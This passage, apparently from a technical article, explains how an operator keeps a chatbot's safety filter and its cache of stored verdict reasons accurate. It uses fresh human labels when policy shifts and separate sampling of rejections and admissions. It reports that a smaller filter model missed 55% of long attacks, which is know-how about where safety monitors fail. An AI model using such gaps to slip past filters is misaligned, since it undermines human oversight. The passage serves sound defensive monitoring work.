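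The operator can make the fallback more cautious by storing each reason with a description of its test cases, such as their language, length and source. The store then applies the reason only to cases that fit the description and sends the rest to the filter. A reason that she tested on short English messages would no longer decide a long message in Swahili. The stored reasons then cover fewer cases, so the filter uses more computing time, but she avoids relying on a precision she never measured.

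The full filter must also handle those cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model in the same experiments, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

### Why wrong verdicts need fresh labels

Rechecking a stored reason against the filter can't reveal that the filter is wrong. At the veterinary practice, the stored reason and the filter agree on every message with "lethal" and "warfarin", so the operator would find no disagreements.

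The right verdict can even change while the messages stay the same. Suppose police report that people have begun to use a common garden product in poisonings, and the company's policy writers decide that the chatbot should stop giving doses for it. Until someone updates the filter, the questions, verdicts and explanations all look as they did the week before, so the operator cannot tell from them that the admissions are now wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters on this situation by keeping the picture the same and changing the policy so that the correct decision reverses.

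Mougan and colleagues cite proofs that, without labels, no method can predict in general how much a model has deteriorated. The operator therefore needs people to judge new cases under the current policy. Old labels can't replace these judgments because they describe old cases and possibly an old policy.

Other models can help decide which cases people should review. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a filter's verdict is correct, using datasets the models hadn't seen. The most consistent approach puts labelled examples in a language model's prompt. Its predictions were more accurate than assuming the filter is always right, by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on the filter. The benefit tended to shrink as the filters became more accurate, and someone still has to supply the labels these models learn from.

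The operator should sample rejections and admissions separately. If the store rejects one message in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 messages will contain about one rejection, which is too few to tell whether most rejections are mistakes. A hundred labelled rejections would be enough. Wrong admissions are harder to find. If one admitted message in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 admitted messages has a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones.
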